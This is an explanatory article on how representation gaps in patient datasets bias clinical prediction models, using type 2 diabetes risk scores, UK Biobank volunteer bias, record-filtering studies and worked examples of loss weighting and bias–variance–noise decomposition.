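# Clinical prediction models trained on biased patient records: how gaps in medical datasets affect the diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and other conditions

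## What a clinical prediction model is and what it needs from patient records

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a person's probability of disease from facts about them. Doctors and health services use these models to decide who should have a blood test, a scan, a drug or a referral. Researchers build the models from data on earlier patients. If a group is missing from those data, or few of its members were ever tested for the disease, the model's estimates for that group may be too low or too high. Clinics may then miss some people who are ill and send others for tests they don't need.

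A model's predictors are the facts it uses about a patient, such as age or body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). Its label is the recorded outcome that researchers train it to predict, and its target population is the people on whom doctors mean to use it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) cite more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few reach routine use, they write, and a basic reason is that researchers often fail to test them fairly on their target population.

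Type 2 diabetes is a good disease for studying the problem because it is common and a blood test can detect it, yet a large share of the people who have it do not know they do.

### How doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes, and whom they miss

In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that regulates blood glucose, and does not make enough extra insulin to compensate. It accounts for 90–95% of all diabetes. The American Diabetes Association's practice committee (2025), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, gives these thresholds:

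- HbA1c of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) or more. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. It reflects average blood glucose over about two to three months.
- Fasting plasma glucose of 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or more, after at least eight hours without calories.
- Plasma glucose of 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) or more two hours after a drink containing 75 grams of glucose. This is the oral glucose tolerance test.

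A person without clear symptoms needs two abnormal results for a diagnosis, either from two different tests or from the same test on two occasions. With classic symptoms, such as great thirst and unexplained weight loss, a single glucose reading of at least 200 mg/dL at any time of day is enough. The three tests identify slightly different groups of people, and the two-hour test finds more cases than the other two. So the number of people with diabetes in a dataset depends partly on which test the researchers used.

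All three miss many cases. Glucose rises gradually, early type 2 diabetes may cause no symptoms, and people who feel well have little reason to ask for a test. In the United States, 40.1 million people have diabetes, according to *A U.S. Report Card* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* gives the same total for 2023 and divides it into 29.1 million people with a diagnosis and 11 million, or about 27%, without one.

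The undiagnosed share is higher worldwide. The International Diabetes Federation's *IDF Atlas 11th Edition 2025 Global Factsheet* (2025) puts it at 43% of adults with diabetes, or 252 million people, almost 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. A separate study of people aged 15 and over estimated it at 44%, according to HealthDay's *Nearly half of people with diabetes unaware of their illness* (2025).

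Estimates of the share agree more closely than estimates of the total. Genitsaridi, Salpea and colleagues (2026), in *11th edition of the IDF Diabetes Atlas*, estimate that 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024, with an uncertainty interval of 587 to 591 million. WHO's *Diabetes* (2026) gives a figure of 830 million people in 2022. The IDF figure covers only ages 20 to 79, but that can explain only part of the 240 million gap. Genitsaridi and colleagues worked from 246 studies and extrapolated to countries that had none, and their narrow interval evidently leaves out much of the uncertainty in this method.

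Health services cannot easily give everyone a blood test every year, so prediction models help decide whom to test. The American Diabetes Association committee recommends that adults without symptoms first be assessed for risk factors or with a validated risk calculator, which helps the doctor decide whether a blood test is appropriate. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also recommends such tools, according to *Abdominal MRI‐Derived Liver, Visceral Fat, and Pancreatic Phenotypes Improve Prediction*. The score is not a diagnosis, but a person whose score is too low may never get the blood test that would have revealed the mistake.

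### Fitting a model with three predictors

*Development and Validation of a Simple Risk Score* (Bernabe-Ortiz, Smeeth and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple score from Peru for finding undiagnosed diabetes in places where clinics cannot always measure glucose. The researchers started with a national survey that had tested people's fasting glucose, then excluded anyone who was under 35, had no glucose result or had already been diagnosed with diabetes. Among the remaining 2,472 people, the researchers counted 48 (about 2%) with undiagnosed diabetes.

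The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It works with the odds of disease, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. The natural logarithm of the odds is a sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + 0.61 × (aged 55 or over) + 0.85 × (parent or sibling with diabetes) + 0.74 × (waist 90 to under 100 cm) + 1.40 × (waist 100 cm or more)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true of the person and 0 if not. Software finds the numbers, or coefficients, by searching for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Every person in the data contributes one term to that calculation, so a large group normally moves the coefficients more than a small one.

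Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which that risk factor multiplies the odds. The coefficient for having a diabetic relative is 0.85, and e^0.85 is about 2.3, so a person with a diabetic relative has about 2.3 times the odds of someone of the same age band and waist who has no diabetic relative. Someone with a diabetic relative, a waist of 104 cm and an age of 60 has about 17 times the odds of someone with none of the risk factors.

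Converting the seventeenfold increase into a probability requires b₀, the intercept, which sets the risk of a person for whom every bracket is 0. The paper does not print b₀, but it reports that about 0.4% of the people with no risk factors had undiagnosed diabetes, which puts b₀ at roughly −5.5. The 60-year-old's total is then −5.5 + 0.61 + 0.85 + 1.40 = −2.64, or a probability of just under 7%. This is only an illustration, because the 0.4% rests on about three people. Other researchers publish the whole equation. *A Review of Diabetes Prediction Equations in African Descent Populations* lists the Cambridge Risk Score with an intercept of −6.322 and an increase of 0.063 for every year of age.

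Bernabe-Ortiz and colleagues rounded the coefficients up to whole points for use in a clinic. A patient can get one point for age, one for having a relative with diabetes, and one or two for waist size, for a total of 0 to 4. The only equipment a health worker needs is a tape measure.

This is a diagnostic model, since it estimates the chance that a person has the disease now. A prognostic model, such as the German Diabetes Risk Score, estimates the chance of getting it later. According to *Low health literacy is associated with higher risk of type 2 diabetes*, more than 63 points on that score means a risk above 10% of developing type 2 diabetes within five years. A diagnostic model needs everyone to be tested for the disease at about the time the predictors are collected, while a prognostic model needs follow-up data on people who did not have the disease at the start. Bernabe-Ortiz and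 colleagues tried their score as a prognostic model using a follow-up study in which the researchers could not reach about 12% of participants again.

### What the score does to 1,000 people

The researchers also carried out an external validation, which means testing a finished model on people from another place, time or source than its training data. They used a second Peruvian study, in which 2.9% of participants had undiagnosed diabetes, and flagged everyone with two points or more. Scaled to 1,000 people, their results look like this:

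| | Undiagnosed diabetes | No diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (2 points or more) | 20 | 399 | 419 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 572 | 581 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

(The paper's discussion puts the number missed at 6, but its own sensitivity gives 9.) Three basic measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags: 20 / 29, or about 70%.
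- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves alone: 572 / 971, or 59%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 20 / 419, or 4.8%.

PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. Its general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 10% had undiagnosed diabetes, the PPV would be about 16%. A difference in PPV between two groups is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the model works worse in one of them.

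These measures all depend on the threshold, the predicted risk (here, the number of points) at or above which a person goes for a test. Bernabe-Ortiz and colleagues chose two points because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to choosing a threshold this way because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. They want doctors to decide how many false alarms they would accept to find one case. For a model of ovarian cancer, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. In Peru, a false alarm leads only to a blood test. Lowering the threshold to one point would find 27 of the 29 cases instead of 20, but would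 require about 385 more blood tests per 1,000 people. Whether that is worth it depends on the clinic's budget.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Peruvian score had an AUC of 0.73 in the data used to develop it and 0.68 in the second study, and some drop of this kind is usual.

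But the AUC measures only how well the predictions are ordered. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the model would then give a woman at extreme risk of cancer a predicted risk near zero. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, would reveal that error. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 of the people it gives a 5% risk have the disease. The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the observed prevalence, and a fuller one plots predicted against observed risk over the whole range. A model can pass both checks on a whole population and still underestimate the risk for one group within it.

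Calibration also tends to be poorly reported for published scores. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, note that assessing it requires the complete model, including the baseline risk. The Peruvian paper omits the intercept, so outsiders cannot check its probabilities directly. It does report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test of fit on the development data, but Binuya and colleagues found that methodologists widely discourage this test because it often fails to detect problems.

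### Where the data come from

Electronic health records hold the diagnosis codes, prescriptions, measurements and laboratory results that clinics record during care. They contain a glucose result only if somebody ordered the test. Insurance claims are the bills that clinics send to insurers. They cover many people, but they usually contain codes without test results and exclude uninsured people.

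In a research cohort, scientists recruit people, measure them in a standard way and follow them for years. This is expensive and misses people who decline or drop out. An examination survey combines interviews with physical measurements and blood tests in a sample of a population, so it can detect undiagnosed diabetes. But the survey still relies partly on people's memory. In the main American survey, people count as "diagnosed" if they say a health professional has ever told them they had diabetes (NCHS, *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, 2024).

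Telephone surveys record only people's answers. Wojcik, Gjelsvik and Goldman (2010), in *Identifying Populations at High Risk for Diabetes*, applied a Danish risk score to 1,969 adults in a Rhode Island health survey who reported no diabetes diagnosis, and classed 436 of them as high-risk. The survey took no blood samples, so it could not show which of the 436 had diabetes. Finally, some files in public repositories are copies of good surveys, but others come with little or no information about who collected the data.

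### Four kinds of representation gap

A representation gap is a difference between the dataset and the target population in who is included, how many they are, or how well they are recorded. It can take four forms.

A dataset may leave out a group entirely. The second Peruvian study recruited nobody from the Amazon rainforest, so it could not test whether the score works there.

A dataset may include a group but have too few patients from it. Collins and colleagues demonstrated the effect of small samples using a model that predicts death after injury, to which they added ten predictors that were random noise. The model had an AUC of 0.815 when fitted on over 20,000 patients. When they refitted it on small samples and tested each version on the patients it was fitted on, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A large dataset can still have a sample that small for one ethnic group or region.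 The survey in Peru had 48 cases across five regions, an average of fewer than ten per region.

Predictors may be poorly measured for some groups. The German researchers estimated waist circumference from height, weight and age because most people do not know theirs. If such a formula is less accurate for one group's build, the predicted risks for that group will also be less accurate, even if the data include many of its members.

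The label may also be wrong. A model trained on diagnosis codes treats everyone with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy, and in the United States that is more than a quarter of people with the disease. When such errors are more common in one group than in another, the result is label bias, which more data of the same kind will not fix.

These gaps don't necessarily cause errors. A model can do without a group's records if people in that group have the same risk as other people with the same predictor values. As a check, Bernabe-Ortiz and colleagues left the rainforest participants out of their development data and got similar results, though they had so few cases that only a large difference would have been visible. They also tested foreign scores on their second Peruvian sample. Scores from Rotterdam and India did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. A score from Kuwait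 reached 0.62, which was not statistically distinguishable from the AUC of their own score. None of the three foreign scores had Peruvians in its training data, and only a test on Peruvians could show which would fail.

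## How patient groups go missing from medical datasets

Before a researcher can use a patient's data, the patient has to reach a clinic or a study, and someone there has to record the relevant facts. Many datasets also require the patient's consent. The patient must then fit the study's inclusion rules, and the record must not be removed during data cleaning. People drop out at every step, and some groups drop out more than others. For example, a hypothetical 38-year-old woman with undiagnosed type 2 diabetes who rents her home, moves often and has no regular doctor could drop out at any of these steps.

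### The representation ratio

The representation ratio measures how much a group has shrunk or grown on the way into the data:

representation ratio = group's share of the dataset / group's share of the target population

A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. At 0.5, the group's share of the dataset is half what it should be.

Researchers who study clinical trials use a related measure, the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which divides a group's share of trial participants by its share of people with the disease. *Twenty-year trends in racial and ethnic enrollment* describes it for diabetes trials. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* counts a group as under-represented below 0.8 and over-represented above 1.2. By that standard, women are under-represented in trials of two major classes of newer diabetes drugs. *Underrepresentation of Women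 in Recent Landmark Kidney Trials* reports ratios of 0.70 for SGLT2 inhibitors and 0.72 for GLP-1 receptor agonists.

How underrepresented a group is depends heavily on the target population. In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman built diabetes models from Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. Non-Western migrants make up 1.3% of Lifelines, 3.2% of the region and nearly 15% of the whole country. Their share of the dataset is therefore about 0.4 times their share of the target population if doctors use the model in the north, and about 0.09 times if they use it nationally. Lifelines had too little ethnic diversity for the researchers to test how representation affected the models' performance by ethnicity.

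### Reaching care and leaving a record

Hospital and clinic records come from people who attend. *Supporting long-term condition management* notes that poorer people and people from minority ethnic groups are less likely to go to the same place consistently for care and more likely to rely on emergency departments. If the woman in the example goes to three hospitals in four years, each may have little information about her and no glucose result.

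In its *Implementation advice* on type 2 diabetes, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) lists groups that are under-represented in trials and routine data. They include asylum seekers; homeless people; Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities; trans and non-binary people; older, frailer people; and people with early-onset type 2 diabetes (diagnosed at 40 or younger). NICE gives no figures, and it would be hard to measure how under-represented several of these groups are, since few records include whether a patient is homeless or a Traveller.

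People who do reach care may still have incomplete records. Juhn and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care*, studied existing models that predict asthma attacks in children. They measured each family's socioeconomic status with an index based on housing, then compared the models' balanced error rate in the poorest quarter with the rate in the other three. This rate is the average of the share of children with attacks whom the model missed and the share of children without attacks whom it flagged. For one model, it was 1.35 times as high in the poorest quarter.

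The poorer children's records were also less complete. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of poorer children, compared with 24% of better-off children. Among children who met the criteria for asthma, 12% of the poorer children had no diagnosis, compared with 9.8% of the better-off children.

The missing facts could plausibly have caused the extra errors, but the study doesn't prove it. The study was small and took place at a single site, and poorer children's asthma may be harder to predict for other reasons. By contrast, *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* tested models of childhood obesity built from health records and found that they did slightly better for African American children and for those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes.

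A dataset can also include patients without recording which group they belong to. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, race is unknown for 60% of the 7.1 million patients in the research database, and ethnicity for 73%. With so much information missing, researchers cannot calculate a reliable representation ratio. The entries that do exist may also be wrong.

### Volunteering: UK Biobank

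Research cohorts avoid some of these problems, but they depend on people agreeing to take part. UK Biobank, one of the most heavily used health datasets in the world, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and about 503,000 joined. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) put the participation rate at 5.45% overall, 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. About 9% of people aged 60 or over took part, but only 3% of those aged 40 to 44.

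Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with census data on people of the right age who lived near an assessment centre. Dividing their percentages gives these representation ratios:

| Group | UK Biobank | Eligible population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree or equivalent | 33.6% | 27.8% | 1.21 |
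| Women | 54.6% | 50.8% | 1.07 |
| Ethnicity other than White | 5.4% | 11.2% | 0.48 |
| Unemployed | 1.6% | 3.3% | 0.48 |
| Incapacitated | 3.3% | 6.9% | 0.48 |
| In poor health, by own report | 4.4% | 9.3% | 0.47 |
| Does not own home | 10.1% | 26.4% | 0.38 |

UK Biobank's volunteers are better compared with the people eligible to join than with the national population. The assessment centres were mostly in cities, so the people invited were more ethnically diverse than the country as a whole, but the volunteers were not. Fry and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about ethnicity by comparing the volunteers with the national population of the same age. They found that 94.6% of volunteers were White, compared with 94.5% in the 2001 census and 91.3% in the 2011 census.

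Broad ethnic categories hide larger gaps in some of the groups they combine. Based on counts from Fry and colleagues, the ratio of each group's share of UK Biobank to its share in the 2011 census is about 0.6 for people of Indian origin, 0.36 for people of Pakistani origin and 0.14 for people of Bangladeshi origin, who number only 236 among half a million participants. A researcher who merged the three groups into "South Asian" would mostly be studying people of Indian origin.

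The volunteers are also healthier than the general population. Among men aged 45 to 54, 4.5% said they had diabetes, compared with 8.1% in the Health Survey for England, although the survey's figure is based on fewer than 400 men. At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rates were 46% lower than the national rate for men and 56% lower for women. A diabetes model fitted to these volunteers will tend to have too low an intercept, so it will underestimate risk in an ordinary clinic unless someone corrects the intercept.

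Volunteering can also distort the coefficients. Fry and colleagues argue that a cohort can reveal how a risk factor relates to a disease without being representative, which is often true, but van Alten and colleagues show that it can fail. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were slightly less likely. Selection can produce a reversal like this if older people in poor health stay at home while healthy retired people take part.

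To correct for this, van Alten and colleagues weighted each participant in inverse proportion to the estimated chance that such a person would take part. On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in one set of associations the researchers checked. Most of the links they examined between lifestyle and death changed little, but the link with exercise changed much more. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity had 1.34 times the death rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, their death rate was 2.03 times as high. Weighting also reduced UK Biobank's statistical power to that of a representative sample about a third of its size.

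Some biobanks recruit through hospitals instead. *To weight or not to weight?* reports that the Michigan Genomics Initiative first recruited mainly adults with appointments for procedures that needed anaesthesia, and later added patients from diabetes and mental health clinics. Healthy people with no operation planned therefore had little chance of joining.

### Inclusion rules

The 38-year-old woman would have been too young to volunteer for UK Biobank. She also could not have joined if she lived more than about 25 miles from all 22 assessment centres. The Peruvian researchers whose score appeared in the previous section left out everyone under 35. Age limits like these make sense for a disease that mostly affects older people, but they exclude many of the people who might develop early-onset diabetes. A model built on the remaining data has little or no information about them.

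Follow-up requirements exclude people less visibly, by leaving out patients whom researchers cannot find again. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 690 clinical decision instruments, the scores and rules that doctors look up on the website MDCalc. For 177 of them (26%), the outcome definition involved follow-up. In 70 cases, researchers had to contact at least some patients by telephone or in person, which is harder with patients who are poor, have a physical disability, lack transport or speak another language. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a head injury, left out patients they could not reach.

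The way researchers determine who developed a disease can greatly affect how many participants they lose. In Lifelines, 86% of participants answered the follow-up question on whether they had developed cardiovascular disease, but only 8% answered the equivalent question on diabetes. Vethman and colleagues therefore used glucose and HbA1c measurements instead of the questionnaire to identify who had developed diabetes.

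### Data cleaning

Once a patient is in the file, the researcher decides whether the record is good enough to use. Researchers often keep only complete records. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20% of them in group B. In group B, 30% of records are complete, compared with 50% for everyone else.

- Group B: 200 patients × 0.30 = 60 complete records.
- Everyone else: 800 patients × 0.50 = 400 complete records.
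- Group B's new share: 60 / 460 = 13%.

The filter cut group B's share of the data from 20% to 13%, even though the same rule applied to everyone and nobody chose to exclude the group.

Dividing the group's completion rate by the rate for all records gives the same number, since 46% of records are complete overall and 0.30 / 0.46 is 0.65. This calculation works for any step at which people drop out, and the ratios multiply over several steps. A group with a ratio of 0.8 at each of three steps ends with a ratio of about 0.51. A researcher who checked only the last step would see 0.8, which is just on the usual threshold for under-representation and would not seem alarming.

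*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such filters on the records of nearly 12 million patients from four datasets: Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, Columbia in New York, UK Biobank, and All of Us, an American research programme that deliberately recruits under-represented groups. Some filters required basic facts, such as age and sex or an address. Requiring an address would presumably remove many homeless people. Other filters required at least one diagnosis, prescription or outpatient visit, or a period of observation ranging from one week to six years. The researchers applied each filter separately, so the results don't show what happens when a study uses several together, as many do.

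The filters removed a large part of the hospital data. Requiring a recorded medication kept 33% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 35% at Columbia. Requiring six years of observation kept 18% at Cedars-Sinai and 44% at Columbia. At both hospitals, the group of patients whose race or ethnicity was unknown shrank the most.

Among patients whose race was known, Black patients at Cedars-Sinai lost significantly more than White patients under 16 of the 19 filters. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients lost significantly more under 18, and Black patients were the next most affected. In UK Biobank, White participants lost the least and Black participants the most. The result for Hispanic patients is less clear. According to the paper's discussion, their data were less available than other patients' in every dataset, but in its Columbia results, non-Hispanic patients were the more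 affected group under 10 filters.

These counts are a poor guide to the size of the losses, because with millions of patients even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The All of Us results also need care. Acitores Cortina and colleagues present the programme's dataset as the one whose ethnic mix changed least, but the one-week observation filter kept under 2% of its participants, probably more because of how the programme stores observation periods than how participants use health care. The researchers only counted patients and did not train models on the filtered data, so their results can't show how much the losses matter for predictions.

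Researchers have a good reason to exclude patients with sparse records. A patient with no recorded diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may have been diagnosed at another hospital, and researchers can't tell which from a sparse record. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* argues that researchers should exclude patients whose data fall below a minimum standard, but acknowledges that the remaining group is less healthy than the full patient population.

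Selecting patients by how complete their records are can greatly change how healthy the sample is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and whom doctors had graded by how ill they were. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Requiring complete hospital records therefore favours sick people, and a model developed on such data could overestimate risk. Calls for volunteers favour healthy people, so a model developed on volunteers' data could underestimate it.

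### Who is in the training data, when papers report it

A reader could spot many of these gaps if papers described their patients, but most do not. *The Need for Ethnoracial Equity in Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Management* (Pham, Gamble and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 141 articles on AI for diabetes. Of these, 118 did not mention the participants' race or ethnicity, and only 10 gave race or ethnicity data that could be analysed.

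More recent reviews of other diseases have similar results. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, examined 390 studies of clinical AI and found that 84% did not report the racial composition of their training data and 31% did not report gender. Among American studies, the share that did not report race was lower, at 44%. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* looked for training data on 27 eye disease models and found only seven studies that reported age and gender and five that reported race or ethnicity.

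In the diabetes articles that reported race, participants were on average 69.5% White and 17.1% Black, compared with 76.3% and 13.4% in the US census figures that Pham and colleagues cite. Black Americans were slightly over-represented relative to the census, but they also have a higher rate of diabetes, so their share of a representative diabetes sample would also exceed their census share. Researchers with diverse samples may also be more likely to report race. Native Americans appeared in only two of the articles, although they have the highest rate of diagnosed diabetes of any American ethnic group.

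Obra and colleagues found a clearer skew in the instruments on MDCalc. Participants in the development studies were 73% White and 55% male, and Latino people were significantly under-represented compared with the US population. Of 374 instruments with figures on sex, 242 had more men than women in their studies. Twenty-five had participants of only one sex, which is reasonable for an instrument for testicular torsion but not for a depression scale.

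*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that, among the heart disease papers it reviewed that had data on race or ethnicity, 92% drew more than half of their participants from a single group. This does not by itself show that other groups were underrepresented, because a perfectly representative sample would give the same result in a country where most people belong to one group. It is more worrying that none of the 45 papers in the review, which covered heart disease and covid-19, used a fairness metric to compare the model's performance between groups.

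Medical datasets are often as skewed by age and country as by ethnicity. In *Glucose-ML*, Prioleau, Lu and Cui (2025) collected ten public datasets from wearable glucose sensors, covering 2,559 people with and without diabetes. None of the datasets included children or adolescents. Six came from the United States, two from China, and one each from Spain and Chile. Only four reported race or ethnicity, and in two of those, 87% and 89% of participants were White.

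Most MDCalc instrument authors worked in North America (52%) or Europe (31%). In the sample that Otokiti and colleagues reviewed, the largest share of studies (32%) came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and only 2% came from India and Pakistan. Few came from Africa or the Middle East. Yet most people with undiagnosed diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries. Disease patterns may also differ between regions. The development study for the Kruis score, which helps doctors diagnose irritable bowel syndrome, enrolled more women than men, in line with the pattern in Western countries. In Asia the condition is about equally common in both sexes, so a similar sample would overrepresent women there.

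Obra and colleagues call all of this *potential* bias. They recorded who took part in each development study but did not test whether any instrument was less accurate for the people who were missing.

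## How a small share of the training data distorts a group's predicted risk

A model can predict well for a group that makes up little of its training data, depending largely on whether the same predictor values indicate the same risk in that group as in everyone else.

### Why the fit follows the largest group

Software fits a model by minimizing the loss, which is the penalty for bad predictions averaged over all the training records. In logistic regression, the penalty is −ln(p) for a person with the disease and −ln(1 − p) for a person without it, where p is the person's predicted risk. A predicted risk of 10% therefore adds a penalty of 2.30 if the person has the disease and 0.11 if not.

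The same average can be written as a sum over groups:

training loss = s_A × L_A + s_B × L_B + …

Here s is a group's share of the records and L is the average loss within that group. The software minimises the sum across all groups, so it will avoid a small loss in a large group even when this causes a large loss in a small one. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) writes a model's error over a whole population as the same kind of sum.

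Suppose everyone in a dataset has the same BMI, and BMI is the model's only predictor. Diabetes affects 10% of people in group A and 20% in group B. Group B makes up 10% of the records. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it has to give everyone the same predicted risk. Raising that risk from 10% to 20% would lower the average loss in B by 0.044 and raise it in A by 0.037. But when each group is weighted by its share of the records, the decrease from B is only 0.004 and the increase from A is 0.033, so the fitted risk stays close to A's 10%.

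### Different patients or different risks

Groups may differ in how common each predictor value is, which statisticians call covariate shift. If B's members tend to be heavier than A's, but a BMI of 32 carries the same risk in both groups, a model fitted mostly on A can still predict B's risk correctly. Rolf and colleagues expect only the total number of records to matter in such a case, provided the model does not use group membership.

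The model may predict poorly at BMI values that few people in group A have. A straight line fitted mostly to people with a BMI around 25 may be badly wrong at 40, because linear models approximate a curved relationship well only over a short range. More records from people with a high BMI would help, whichever group they came from.

The same predictor value may also correspond to different risks in different groups, which is often called concept shift. In the example, B's risk is double A's at the same BMI. B might have more of some risk factor that the model leaves out, such as a family history of diabetes. A model can't learn this difference from A's records, however many there are.

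### What happens to the prediction as B's share grows

For a model that gives everyone the same risk, the loss is smallest at the weighted average of the true risks:

predicted risk = s_A × 10% + s_B × 20%

| B's share of the data | Predicted risk for everyone | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 points | 10 points too low |
| 10% | 11% | 1 point too high | 9 points too low |
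| 50% | 15% | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |
| 90% | 19% | 9 points too high | 1 point too low |

Adding more data on B moves the error from one group to the other without removing it. Giving B's records extra weight in the loss would do the same. Collecting ten times as many records would change nothing if each group's share stayed the same.

Suppose a clinic tests everyone with a predicted risk of 12% or more. When B is 10% of the data, the clinic tests nobody at this BMI, although B's true risk is well above the threshold. When B is half the data, it tests everyone at this BMI, including all of A, whose true risk is below the threshold. The usual calibration check would miss both errors, because in a population with the same mix as the training data, the average predicted risk would equal the observed prevalence, at 11% in the first case and 15% in the second.

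### What a group term costs

The obvious remedy is to add a group term, a coefficient that applies only to members of B. The model then predicts 10% for A and, for B, whatever share of B's own records have diabetes. That removes the 9-point error on average, but the estimate now rests on B's records alone. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

where n is the number of people from B. With 100 people the standard error is 4 points, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 1,000 people it is 1.3 points, and the likely range narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%.

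The same reasoning also applies to models with many predictors. *Effective sample size* (2023) shows that a prediction for one patient is as uncertain as the average outcome in a certain number of similar patients. That number can be small for an unusual patient even when the dataset is large.

Whether a group term is worth including depends on how much the groups' risks differ. In the example, leaving it out puts B's predicted risk off by 9 points, so including it gives B better predictions, on average, once the data include about 20 people from B. If B's true risk were 12% instead of 20%, leaving the term out would cause an error of less than 2 points, and including it would improve B's predictions only once the data included about 300 people from B. A developer who doesn't know the true difference can't know in advance which case applies.

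Estimating risk for group B is harder when the predictors have different effects in that group, because each predictor then needs its own group term. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) uses records from American intensive care units with 67 predictors, but only 42 to 68 deaths in each of three minority groups. A separate model for one of these groups would have to estimate 67 coefficients with about one death or fewer per coefficient.

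In experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that predictions could be worse for groups with a small share of the training data when the model was given each person's group, probably because it had so few people from whom to estimate that group's coefficients. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fitted a separate model for each group and found that errors rose in both, since neither model could learn from the other group's records.

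Standard advice on sample size doesn't settle how many people are enough. For models of continuous outcomes, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, point out that current guidelines aim to prevent overfitting and estimate population-level quantities accurately, but don't address how precise the predictions are. Wide intervals around those predictions can make a model less useful and less fair. A companion paper by Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) covers yes-or-no outcomes such as a diagnosis.

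### Bias, variance and noise

In 2018 most work on fair prediction tried to adjust models until their errors came out similar across groups. Chen and colleagues argued that researchers should first find out where the errors came from. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available predictors would make. At this BMI, 20% of B have diabetes, and nothing in the data shows which 20%.
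- Bias is the gap between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many training sets. For B, without a group term, it is 9 points.
- Variance is the error that comes from the luck of which people ended up in the training set. For B, with a group term and 100 people, it is the 4-point standard error.

If error means the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the parts simply add up. (For a count of right and wrong answers, some parts need weights, which can be negative.) With 1,000 records, 100 of them from B, the example gives:

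| | Noise | Bias, squared | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no group term | 0.0900 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0902 |
| B, no group term | 0.1600 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 | 0.1682 |
| B, with group term | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.1616 |

B's total error is almost twice A's, but about nine-tenths of the gap comes from noise, because an outcome with a 20% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. An auditor who compared only the totals would see nearly the same gap before and after the group term corrected B's predictions.

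Only new predictors can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' expected errors without using new information or making worse predictions than the best possible ones. Without new predictors, a clinic would have to make group A's predictions worse on purpose to equalise the errors.

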